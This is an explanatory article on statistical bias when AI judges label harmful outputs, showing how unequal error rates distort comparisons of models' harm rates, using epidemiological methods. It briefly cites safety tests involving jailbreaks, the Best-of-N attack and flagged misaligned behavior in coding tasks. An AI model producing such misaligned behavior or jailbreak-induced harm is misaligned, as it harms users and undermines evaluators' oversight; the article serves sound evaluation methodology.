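# When an AI judge errs differently on different models: biased comparisons of harm rates and how to correct them

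## Counting harmful outputs with an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that reads the output of another model and labels it harmful or harmless. Developers and outside evaluators use AI judges because a safety test can produce tens of thousands of outputs, too many for human experts to read. They mostly use the labels to check whether a new model produces harmful outputs less often than its predecessor or a rival model. Every judge mislabels some outputs. If it mislabels one model's outputs more often than the other's, it can make a safety difference look larger than it is, hide it, or make the less safe model look safer.

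Such comparisons are common in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra was flagged about half as often for higher-severity misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Outside evaluators compare models on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores 56 models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "safer than its predecessor" means in practice that the newer model scored better on a set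 of tests that somebody built.

### How the comparison works

The evaluator gives the same set of prompts to both models and collects their outputs. The judge then assigns each output one label, usually by applying a written policy. OpenAI, for instance, uses language models to grade each output on a metric called "not_unsafe", meaning that the output did not break the relevant company policy. A model's flagged rate is the share of its outputs labeled harmful. The evaluator compares the two flagged rates by taking either their difference, in percentage points, or their ratio.

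Many developers publish the share of outputs that pass rather than the share that fail, a choice that changes the ratio between two models' rates but not the size of the difference. On 112 malicious computer-use tasks, Anthropic reported refusal rates of 85.71% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 93.75% for Claude Opus 5. The difference is 8 points either way. The ratio of the refusal rates is 0.91, which makes the models look nearly equal, but the ratio of the failure rates (14.29% to 6.25%) is 2.3.

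Both models should be tested on the same prompts, because a harm rate depends on the prompts used. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. The same judge should also score both models. The OpenAI system card that reports these benchmarks advises against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time.

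Judge error can still affect a comparison that meets both conditions. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the failures to the grader and the rest to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help. The card does not give the number of failures from each cause, so readers cannot tell how much less safe the newer model was.

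All of this concerns labels on single outputs. A judge that picks the better of two outputs measures a preference, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this calls for different statistics.

### The two-by-two table

To measure a judge's errors, an evaluator needs a second label on each output to treat as true. This reference label normally comes from a human expert. The two labels together place each output in one of four cells of a table. *DART* (2026), a paper on language models whose explanations grow more harmful during training, contains a real table of this kind. Two annotators agreed on labels for 200 cases, and the model DeepSeek-Chat judged the same cases. In the table below, "harmful" means harm drift as the paper defines it.

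| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 82 | 15 | 97 |
| Judge passes | 20 | 83 | 103 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

All the quantities that matter for comparing models come from these nine numbers.

| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate (p) | share of outputs whose reference label is harmful | 102/200 = 51.0% |
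| Flagged rate | share of outputs that the judge labels harmful | 97/200 = 48.5% |
| Sensitivity (Se) | share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags | 82/102 = 0.80 |
| Specificity (Sp) | share of truly harmless outputs that the judge passes | 83/98 = 0.85 |
| False-positive rate (f) | share of truly harmless outputs that the judge flags, 1 − Sp | 15/98 = 0.15 |
| Youden's J | Se + Sp − 1, which equals Se − f | 0.65 |
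| Precision | share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful | 82/97 = 0.85 |
| Signed error (b) | flagged rate minus true harm rate | −2.5 points |

Youden's J measures how well the judge separates harmful from harmless outputs. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. A negative J means the judge flags harmless outputs at a higher rate than harmful ones.

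The signed error in this table is small even though the judge got 35 of the 200 cases wrong, because the 20 harmful cases it missed nearly cancel the 15 harmless ones it wrongly flagged. A flagged rate close to the true rate is therefore weak evidence of a good judge, since this balance can shift when the mix of outputs changes. Judges also differ in which error they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, checked four judges against human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, and ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar also had a safety filter that kept it from judging some outputs, disproportionately the violating ones. A two-by-two table has no cell for those outputs, and an evaluator who drops them leaves harmful outputs out of the count.

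People often confuse precision with sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one column of the table, so a change in the number of harmful outputs does not by itself alter them. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it falls as harm becomes rarer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) calculated that if 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of its strongest judge's warnings would point to real faults, while the same judge would reach 63% if 5% of cases did. The DeepSeek-Chat judge's precision would drop from 0.85 to about 0.10 on a model that was harmful 2% of the time.

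Expert labels are imperfect too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human annotators either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and then treat the resulting labels as the truth. Collot and colleagues instead treat human annotators as another kind of judge, with their own error rates. Taking human labels as the truth is least justified on hard cases, where most of the apparent judge errors lie. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which had judges rate whether answers were accurate, the model GLM-5.3 disagreed with the reference label 121 times, and 106 of those were on items that the benchmark classes as ambiguous. A second panel of experts might have sided with the judge on some of these items. A sensitivity of 0.80 is therefore relative to a particular set of annotators and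 instructions.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

A judge's flags come from two places. A share p of the outputs is truly harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them, which contributes Se·p to the flagged rate. The remaining share, 1 − p, is harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of it, which contributes f·(1 − p). Adding the two gives

flagged rate = Se·p + f·(1 − p).

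Collot and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both start from this equation, although Lee and colleagues take "correct" as the positive label, so that their sensitivity is the judge's success on good outputs. Subtracting p from both sides gives the signed error:

b = f·(1 − p) − (1 − Se)·p.

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the misses. They balance at p = f / (f + 1 − Se). The flagged rate is too high when p is below that point and too low when p is above it. For a judge with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.98, the balance point is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. A model that produces harmful outputs one or two percent of the time is far below that, so this judge will overstate its harm rate.

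Suppose this judge labels 10,000 outputs from each of two models. The true rate of harmful outputs is 2% for model A and 1% for model B. The counts below are expected values, and counts from a real run would vary around them.

| | A: truly harmful | A: truly harmless | A: total | B: truly harmful | B: truly harmless | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 196 | 376 | 90 | 198 | 288 |
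| Passed | 20 | 9,604 | 9,624 | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The flagged rates are 3.76% for A and 2.88% for B. The judge ranks the models correctly but overstates both rates, by 1.76 points for A and 1.88 points for B. More than half of A's flagged outputs are harmless, as are more than two thirds of B's. The measured difference between the models is 0.88 points, which is the true difference of 1 point multiplied by J. The ratio of A's rate to B's is distorted more, falling from 2 to about 1.3.

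### Errors that are the same for both models, and errors that are not

In the tables above, the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on A's outputs as on B's, so its errors are nondifferential misclassification. If sensitivity or specificity depends on which model produced the output, the errors are differential misclassification. Both terms come from epidemiology. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2024) defines them by whether misclassification of disease is equally likely in exposed and unexposed people. Here, the two models correspond to those two groups, and the judge corresponds to the diagnostic test.

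The definition refers only to sensitivity and specificity. Even when these are the same for two models, other measures can differ. In the running example, the judge's precision is 48% on A and 31% on B, and its signed errors also differ, only because B is harmful less often. An evaluator who read a sample of flagged outputs from each model and found many more false alarms among B's might wrongly conclude that the judge was biased against B.

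### Why accuracy and F1 do not settle the matter

Papers and system cards often summarize a judge's performance with a single number, usually accuracy, the share of all outputs that the judge labels correctly, or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Accuracy is nearly useless when harm is rare. In the running example, the judge labels 97.88% of the 20,000 outputs correctly, which is less than the 98.5% it would get by labeling every output harmless.

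Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly lenient or strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at default settings had accuracies of 96.7% and 96.5%, yet 86.4% of GLM-5.3's errors were lenient, against 54.0% of Haiku's. F1 also omits information, because it leaves out the harmless outputs that the judge passes correctly. Collot and colleagues describe a case from their work at Meta with 1,000 labeled outputs, 8.3% of them violations. One judge had Se 0.76 and Sp 0.85, and another had Se 0.57 and Sp 0.92. Accuracy and F1 both favored the second judge, but the first had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it would have preserved more of any true difference between two models, provided that its error rates were the same on both.

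That proviso is the larger problem, because an overall score counts errors without tracking which model's outputs they were on. The table below compares the judge from the running example with a second judge that catches the same harmful outputs and also makes 394 false alarms, but makes more of them on model B than the first judge does.

| | Judge from the running example | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
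| Accuracy over all 20,000 outputs | 97.88% | 97.88% |
| F1 over all 20,000 outputs | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| False alarms on A's outputs | 196 | 98 |
| False alarms on B's outputs | 198 | 296 |
| Flagged rate of A | 3.76% | 2.78% |
| Flagged rate of B | 2.88% | 3.86% |

The second judge makes B look more harmful than A, although A actually produces harmful outputs twice as often. This judge's false-positive rate is 1% on A and 3% on B, but accuracy and F1 don't reveal this difference. Youden's J doesn't either if the evaluator computes it over the pooled outputs, since both judges then have Se 0.90, f 0.02 and J 0.88. To tell the two judges apart, the evaluator needs reference labels on outputs from both A and B, and separate error rates for each model. Collot and colleagues similarly write that a good set of labeled examples for testing judges must include responses from multiple models.

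## Equal judge error and the shrinking of differences

Suppose a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model it labels. Its errors then shrink the difference between two models' harm rates by a fixed factor, Youden's J, whatever the true rates are. To see why, collect the terms of the flagged-rate equation that contain p:

flagged rate = Se·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (Se − f)·p = f + J·p.

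A model that never produced a harmful output would still have a flagged rate of f, and every additional point of true harm adds J points. Because f is the same for both models, it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one flagged rate from the other:

flagged rate of A − flagged rate of B = J × (true rate of A − true rate of B).

This is why the judge in the running example, with a J of 0.88, measured a difference of 0.88 points. A ratio shrinks by more because the false alarms do not cancel from it. The same is true of the odds ratio, a common measure in epidemiology that divides one group's odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by the other's.

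| Measure | True value | Value from the judge's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1.00 point | 0.88 points |
| Ratio | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 1.32 |

A one-point change in sensitivity affects the measured difference as much as a one-point change in specificity. A judge with Se 0.80 and Sp 0.98 has a J of 0.78, and so does a judge with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.88. Both would shrink the 1-point difference to 0.78 points.

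Equal error also makes a real difference harder to detect. With 10,000 independent outputs from each model, the difference measured by a perfect judge would on average be 5.8 standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation). With the judge in the running example, it is only 3.5 standard errors above zero, because the judge shrinks the difference and its false alarms add random variation. This judge would need about 2.8 times as many outputs to match the perfect judge. But equal error does not on average create a difference between two equally harmful models, because their expected flagged rates are equal too.

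### The bias-toward-the-null rule

Epidemiologists call this shrinkage "bias toward the null", where the null is the value that means no difference (0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio). Their rule is that if a yes-or-no classification has the same error rates in both groups, the measured association will on average be closer to the null than the true association.

The idea goes back to Bross's *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), which uses the example of a large mental health survey. Psychiatrists cannot diagnose every respondent, so the researchers classify people by questionnaire score and accept some errors in both directions. Bross showed that ignoring such errors can badly bias estimates of proportions, and calculated how much the errors reduce statistical power. In 1977 Copeland, Checkoway and colleagues analyzed relative risk, the ratio of the rates in two groups. CTSpedia's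 teaching page *Example of Misclassification Bias* draws on their analysis to show how quickly the ratio falls when specificity drops and the outcome is uncommon. In 1980 Greenland extended the theory to studies that adjust for other variables, where errors in those variables can leave some confounding in place.

*A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) gives a worked example from record linkage. Linkage software matches people to entries in a registry, such as a register of deaths, and sometimes misses a true match or makes a false one. In the example, 5,000 people have a risk factor and 5,000 do not. The true event rates are 10% and 5%, so the true relative risk is 2. The software has Se 0.90 and Sp 0.95.

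| | With the risk factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 500 | 250 |
| True events detected | 450 | 225 |
| False events added | 225 | 237.5 |
| Events counted | 675 | 462.5 |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 9.25% |

The measured relative risk is 675/462.5, or 1.46. The measured difference is 4.25 points, which is the true 5 points multiplied by a J of 0.85.

Error rates with the same J can change a ratio by different amounts. Moore and colleagues also examined a real linkage of 85,203 prison inmates in New South Wales to death records, with Se 0.884 and Sp 0.997, which gives the same J as the running example, 0.88. Correction raised the relative risk of death for men with a psychiatric hospital admission only from 2.03 to 2.09, because false matches were rare and deaths were fairly common.

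Much of the epidemiological literature concerns errors in the exposure (the risk factor under study). Comparing two models is simpler because the evaluator knows which model wrote each output, so only the harm label can be wrong. Drug trials have the same structure. In *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, Cappelleri and Chambers (2021) reanalyzed a sildenafil trial that identified responders using a questionnaire with Se 0.97 and Sp 0.88. The observed response rates were 48% on the drug and 14% on placebo. Dividing this 34-point difference by J gives a corrected difference of about 40 points.

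### Where the rule fails

The rule has conditions that people tend to leave out. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) lists several. The error rates must be exactly equal, the errors must be independent of errors in other variables, a variable with more than two categories needs further conditions, and no other bias, such as selection bias, may interact with the errors. J must also be positive.

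Even when all the conditions hold, the rule describes an average over many repetitions of a study, so a single study can still overestimate a difference. Jurek and colleagues simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed, and misclassified the exposure with sensitivity and specificity both 0.80. When the true relative risk was 1.5 and 1% of unexposed people became cases, the average estimate was 1.28, but 19% of the studies gave an estimate above 1.5, and 9% gave one below 1, the wrong direction. Overestimates became rarer as the true effect, the baseline risk or the error rates grew.

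The same thing happens when an evaluator compares models. In the running example with 1,000 outputs per model, the flagged difference exceeds the true difference about 44% of the time and has the wrong sign about 14% of the time. The chance that it exceeds the true difference falls to about 32% with 10,000 outputs per model and about 7% with 100,000.

**Dependent errors.** *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (2026) gives the example of people who report their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. Someone who answers one question wrongly may be more likely to answer the other wrongly too. This can't happen when the groups are two known models, but it can when the judge also assigns the groups. Suppose a judge labels the topic and harmfulness of 4,000 outputs. Half are medical, and 5% of each half are harmful. The judge misreads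 5% of outputs at random, labels all of those "medical" and "harmful", and makes no other mistakes. Each label on its own then has equal error rates across the groups. Even so, the judge flags 14% of the outputs it labels medical (295 of 2,100) and 5% of the others (95 of 1,900), a difference created entirely by its errors.

When there are more than two exposure levels, equal error can exaggerate or reverse the effect at a middle level, as Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) showed with constructed examples in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect toward the null value?* In two of their examples, even the overall trend changed direction. Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios towards the null*, found a similar reversal after adding random error to real blood-test results from cattle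 and water buffalo, grouped into four bands. Before the error was added, a result in one middle band was 3.3 times as likely in an infected animal as in an uninfected one. Under four of the six kinds of added error, that ratio fell below 1, so the same result appeared to be evidence against infection.

Judges that grade severity can have this problem. Suppose 4% of model A's outputs are severely harmful and 2% are mildly harmful, while 1% of model B's are severely harmful and 3% are mildly harmful. If the judge labels half of all severe outputs "mild" and makes no other errors, it reports mild harm in 4% of A's outputs and 3.5% of B's. A appears to produce more mild harm than B, although it produces less. The total harm rates, 6% for A and 4% for B, remain correct.

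When J is negative, the more harmful model is expected to look safer. With Se 0.30 and f 0.40, for example, J is −0.10, and a model that is truly 1 point more harmful than another looks 0.1 points safer on average. Fosgate calls such severe misclassification unrealistic. A negative J is more plausible within a narrow category than over a whole test, for instance if a judge flags warnings that name a danger and passes harmful instructions in neutral wording. Collot and colleagues note that reversing such a judge's labels would fix the problem, but an evaluator needs reference labels to know that J is negative.

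A judge can have the same overall error rates on two models but different error rates within each category of prompt. In the table below, the true harm rates are 2% for A and 1% for B in both categories, the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 throughout, and each category supplies half of the prompts.

| | f on A | f on B | Flagged rate of A | Flagged rate of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry prompts | 1% | 3% | 2.78% | 3.87% | −1.09 points |
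| Cybersecurity prompts | 3% | 1% | 4.74% | 1.89% | +2.85 points |
| All prompts | 2% | 2% | 3.76% | 2.88% | +0.88 points |

The overall measured difference shrinks exactly as the rule predicts, but the chemistry difference has the wrong sign and the cybersecurity difference is nearly three times its true size. An evaluator who reports results by category needs the judge's error rates to be equal across models within each category. A change in the mix of prompts would also make the overall error rates unequal.

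Approximately equal error rates do not guarantee shrinkage either. In *Brief Report: How Far From Non-Differential Does Exposure or Disease Misclassification Have to Be*, Jurek, Greenland and Maldonado (2008) present examples in which nearly equal error rates exaggerate an association. They advise against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts of the study. In the running example, false-positive rates of 2.13% on A and 2.00% on B would be enough to cancel the shrinkage, making the expected flagged difference slightly more than 1 point. A validation set of ordinary size could not detect that 0.13-point gap.

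### Why a noisy judge does not imply a larger gap

The rule holds only on average, so a noisy judge does not guarantee that the true gap is larger than the observed one. Epidemiologists often assume that errors are equal and then mistakenly treat the observed result as an underestimate. Jurek and colleagues trace this mistake back to at least 1958, when Lilienfeld and Graham published a study of circumcision and cervical cancer. Lilienfeld and Graham believed that the errors in their data were unequal, but wrote that equal errors would have masked a true association, which they could not be sure of for a single study. *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, likewise warns that bias toward the null is "only an expectation" when the errors are in the outcome.

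Suppose an evaluator observes a gap of 0.88 points with 10,000 outputs per model, and knows that J is exactly 0.88 for both. The best estimate of the true gap is then 1.00 point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 1.56. Much of that interval lies below the observed 0.88. The evaluator can say that the true gap is more likely larger than the observed gap than smaller, but not that it must be larger. Jurek and colleagues accept about the same conclusion for a single study, but only if the researchers can argue that the net bias from all sources is toward the null.

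Correcting for equal judge error does not make it more certain which model is worse. Greenland and Gustafson (2006) make this point in the title of their paper, *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty that an observed association is in the correct direction*. When J is known, the correction divides both the estimated difference and its standard error by J, so a difference that was 3.5 standard errors from zero remains 3.5 standard errors from zero. If J is estimated, the correction adds uncertainty.

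The inference is weakest for small tests that people notice because the results are statistically significant. With 1,000 outputs per model, the flagged difference in the running example must be at least about 1.6 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true difference is 1 point, so almost every significant result in the right direction overstates it, even though the judge shrinks differences on average.

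### Choosing a judge by J

Because J is the factor by which a judge scales true differences, Collot and colleagues argue that developers should use it to choose between judges. For reporting, they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J but uses the familiar scale from 0 to 1. The judge in the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Unlike accuracy, precision and F1, balanced accuracy does not depend on how many of the labeled examples are harmful. It also stays the same if the developer treats "harmless" as the positive label.

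They tested the recommendation in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each had three judges, with sensitivity and false-positive rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose flagged rates put the most pairs of models in the right order. The simulation then scored every judge on a separate set of labeled examples and recorded how often each metric picked the best judge. "Macro-F1" in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless labels.

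| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The main text describes 200 outputs per model and 800 labeled examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. In further runs, balanced accuracy still performed best when violations were rare among the labeled examples, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled. Adding labels beyond 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference.

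The size of the advantage may not carry over to real safety tests. Half of the simulated judges have a negative J, and few developers would consider using such a judge. Most of the simulated models also misbehave far more often than 1% or 2% of the time. False alarms shrink the difference and also add random variation, which J doesn't measure but which matters when harm is that rare. For example, with 10,000 outputs per model, the two judges with a J of 0.78 from the start of this section give different results. The difference between A and B is about 3.1 standard errors from zero with the judge that has Sp 0.98, but only about 1.6 with the one that has Sp 0.88.

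A judge with a lower J can still be slightly better at detecting a difference. In the Meta case described earlier, the difference between models A and B would be 1.18 standard errors from zero with the higher-J judge and 1.23 with the other. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the higher-J judge would be better at detecting the difference. A developer choosing a judge for rare harms should therefore calculate J and also how many standard errors from zero the difference would be at the harm rates they expect.

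These calculations and the simulation all assume that each judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on every model. Collot and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and warn that a judge biased toward particular models can distort the comparison, whichever metric the developer used to choose the judge.

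## False positives and the ratio of rare harm rates

A judge's false positives set a floor under the expected flagged rate, since f + J·p cannot fall below f, however small p is. For the judge in the running example, the floor is 2%, so the expected pass rate cannot exceed 98%.

Near the floor, most flags are false alarms, so the two models' flagged rates look alike even when their true rates do not:

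flagged ratio = (f + J·pA) / (f + J·pB).

The table below applies this to the judge from the running example. The true ratio is 2 in every row.

| True rates of A and B | Flagged rate of A | Flagged rate of B | Flagged ratio | Precision on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.81 | 92% |
| 2% and 1% | 3.76% | 2.88% | 1.31 | 48% |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 2.176% | 2.088% | 1.04 | 8% |
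| 0.02% and 0.01% | 2.018% | 2.009% | 1.004 | 0.9% |

The measured difference is 88% of the true difference in every row, but the measured ratio falls toward 1. A developer who halved a model's harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would report a reduction of only 4%.

How far the ratio sinks depends on how f compares with the safer model's true rate. If R is the true ratio, then

flagged ratio − 1 = (R − 1) × J·pB / (f + J·pB).

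The last fraction is one half when pB equals f/J, which is about 2.3% for this judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would measure a true ratio of 2 as at least 1.9 only if its false-positive rate were no more than a tenth of B's true rate. That limit is 0.1% when B is harmful 1% of the time, and 0.01% when B is harmful 0.1% of the time.

Few judges come close to that. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran several judges on the same 1,040 responses to a jailbreak attack, 48 of which a human annotator had labeled harmful. On the 992 harmless responses, the false-positive rate was 0.6% for the HarmBench classifier, 2.0% for Llama Guard 3, 2.7% for a simple search for refusal phrases and 4.5% for OpenAI's moderation classifier.

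General-purpose models can also have a high floor of false positives. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used GPT-5 to check 1,250 responses for four kinds of harm, which makes 5,000 decisions. Human annotators had marked 146 of these as harmful. GPT-5 caught 70 of them and wrongly flagged 233 others, so its flagged rate was 6.1% when the true rate was 2.9%. On the prompts, where the true rate was 17%, the same grader's precision was 0.82, compared with 0.23 on the responses. Its false-positive rate was similar on both, at about 4% on the prompts and 5% on the responses. Its sensitivity was also lower on the responses, but precision fell mostly because harm was rarer. A developer who tested this grader only on material with plenty of harm would not notice the problem.

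### Missed harms leave the ratio intact

Unlike false alarms, misses alone don't bias the ratio if the judge's sensitivity is the same for both models. With no false alarms, f is 0 and J equals Se, so the flagged rates are Se·pA and Se·pB. Dividing one by the other cancels Se and leaves the true ratio, while the difference shrinks to Se times its true value. Moore and colleagues derive this result for record linkage, and *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* (De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues, 2018) derives it for vaccine studies.

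A judge that misses half of all harmful outputs but never flags a harmless one has a J of only 0.50. Yet if two models have true harm rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the ratio of their flagged rates under this judge is 2 on average. The judge from the running example has a J of 0.88 but gives a ratio of 1.04. Even a very small false-positive rate can noticeably distort the ratio when events are rare. In an example from Moore and colleagues with Se 0.99 and Sp 0.999, a true ratio of 2 appears as 1.98 when the higher rate is 10%, but as 1.83 when it is 1%.

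De Smedt and colleagues also point out that when a judge has the same error rates on both models, correcting the ratio requires an estimate of specificity but not of sensitivity. The evaluator subtracts the false positive rate, f, from both flagged rates and divides one result by the other. When the flagged rates are close to f, a small error in f can change the ratio a lot. With true rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, an evaluator who estimated f at 2.05% when it was 2.00% would calculate a ratio of 3.3 instead of 2.

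### The cost in sample size

False positives also make a difference between rare harm rates expensive to detect. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of finding a real difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. A standard approximation for the number of outputs needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [qA(1 − qA) + qB(1 − qB)] / (qA − qB)²,

where qA and qB are the rates that the evaluator would observe, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With true labels in the running example, qA and qB are 0.02 and 0.01:

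n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

With the judge's labels they are 0.0376 and 0.0288:

n = 7.84 × (0.0362 + 0.0280) / 0.0088² ≈ 6,500.

The next table repeats the calculation at rates ten times lower and adds the judge that misses half of all harms but raises no false alarms.

| True rates of A and B | True labels | Judge with Se 0.90, Sp 0.98 | Judge with Se 0.50, Sp 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
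| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 6,500 | 4,700 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 422,000 | 47,000 |

When both rates fall tenfold, the squared difference in the denominator falls a hundredfold. With true labels, the random variation in the numerator falls about tenfold, so the evaluator needs ten times as many outputs. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the variation falls much less because the false alarms remain, so the evaluator needs 65 times as many. With the judge that misses half of the harms, the evaluator needs about twice as many outputs as with true labels, at either pair of rates.

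A larger sample makes the difference detectable but does not correct the ratio. An evaluator who labeled 422,000 outputs from each model would probably find a statistically significant difference, but would still report a ratio of about 1.04.

### The same problem in vaccine studies

Vaccine studies have the same problem because they measure effectiveness as one minus the ratio of the disease rate among vaccinated people to the rate among unvaccinated people. If a study of an influenza vaccine counts anyone with a cough and a fever as a case, it includes illnesses from other viruses, which the vaccine cannot prevent. These false cases add about the same amount to both rates and make the vaccine look less effective than it is. *Influenza Vaccination of Healthcare Workers* calls this the principle of dilution.

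The dilution can be large. In one scenario from De Smedt and colleagues, a vaccine is 70% effective, 15% of unvaccinated children catch influenza, and 30% of all children get a similar illness from another cause. A study that counted every such illness as influenza would find 34.5 cases per 100 vaccinated children and 45 per 100 unvaccinated children, and so estimate the effectiveness at 23%. In the simulations, measured effectiveness fell when the diagnosis was less specific, but did not change when its sensitivity was lowered from 1 to as little as 0.5.

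The dilution is noticeable even with an excellent test. Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, simulated 16 scenarios 1,000 times each. Every simulated study had 10,000 people, 70% of them vaccinated, and 20% of the unvaccinated had the disease. The true odds ratio was 0.1 or 0.2, and the test's sensitivity was 0.925 or 0.975. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the median estimate was 1.01 to 1.03 times the true odds ratio, not exactly 1, because sensitivity does not cancel completely from an odds ratio. With a specificity of 0.99, the median estimate was 1.08 to 1.38 times the true value, a range that includes scenarios with unequal sensitivity. At the upper end, a vaccine that was truly 90% effective would appear about 86% effective. The disease in these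 simulations was far more common than harmful outputs usually are, and the dilution would be greater for rarer events.

*Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes* (Hansen, 2024) considers studies that count every infected hospital patient as a COVID-19 case, including people admitted for something else. In one scenario with a million people in each group, COVID-19 itself sends 160 vaccinated and 2,000 unvaccinated people to the hospital, so the vaccine is 92% effective. Another 1,597 vaccinated and 1,960 unvaccinated patients are infected but were admitted for other reasons. Counting them lowers the measured effectiveness to 55.6%. If admissions for other reasons were 20 times rarer, the estimate would be 88.6%. Hansen concludes that researchers should choose outcome definitions that minimize false cases rather than missed ones.

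Real data show the expected pattern. *Effectiveness of the 10-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine (PCV-10) in Children in Chile* reports an effectiveness of 11.2% against hospitalization or death from pneumonia of any kind, and 20.7% when the analysis counted only bacterial or unspecified pneumonia. The rise is consistent with dilution, but because the true effectiveness is unknown, we can't tell how much dilution remains in the higher estimate.

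Haine, Dohoo and Dufour (2018), in *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies*, reached a similar conclusion about disease incidence, the rate at which new cases appear. They simulated 1,000 studies of 1,000 observations for each of six combinations of prevalence and incidence, with a true risk ratio of about 3. The errors in the incidence and the risk ratio depended mainly on the test's specificity and on how common the disease was. With perfect sensitivity but a specificity of 0.87, for example, a true incidence of 0.10 appeared as 0.22. Some of the bias in their risk ratios has no counterpart in model comparisons, because the same imperfect test was also used to select who was healthy enough to enter the study. But their warning that a larger study narrows the confidence interval without correcting the ratio also applies to model comparisons.

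### False flags under repeated sampling

Some safety tests sample many outputs for each prompt and count the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them, because a real attacker can keep trying. But every extra sample is another chance for a false positive. If the judge flags each harmless output independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false positive among n harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

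| Harmless outputs sampled per prompt | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

With a false-positive rate f of 1% and 100 samples per prompt, a model that never produced a harmful output would appear to fail on 63% of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. With 10,000 attempts, even an f of 0.01% would falsely flag 63% of prompts.

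This raised floor makes models look even more alike. Suppose each output has a 0.2% chance of being harmful for model A and a 0.1% chance for model B, on every prompt. The true share of prompts with at least one harmful output in 100 samples is then 18% for A and 10% for B. With the judge from the running example, the measured rates would be 89% and 88%.

In practice, false flags are not fully independent, because some prompts produce harmless answers that a judge repeatedly flags as harmful. False flags cluster on those prompts, so the share of prompts with at least one false flag is lower than the formula gives for the same average f.

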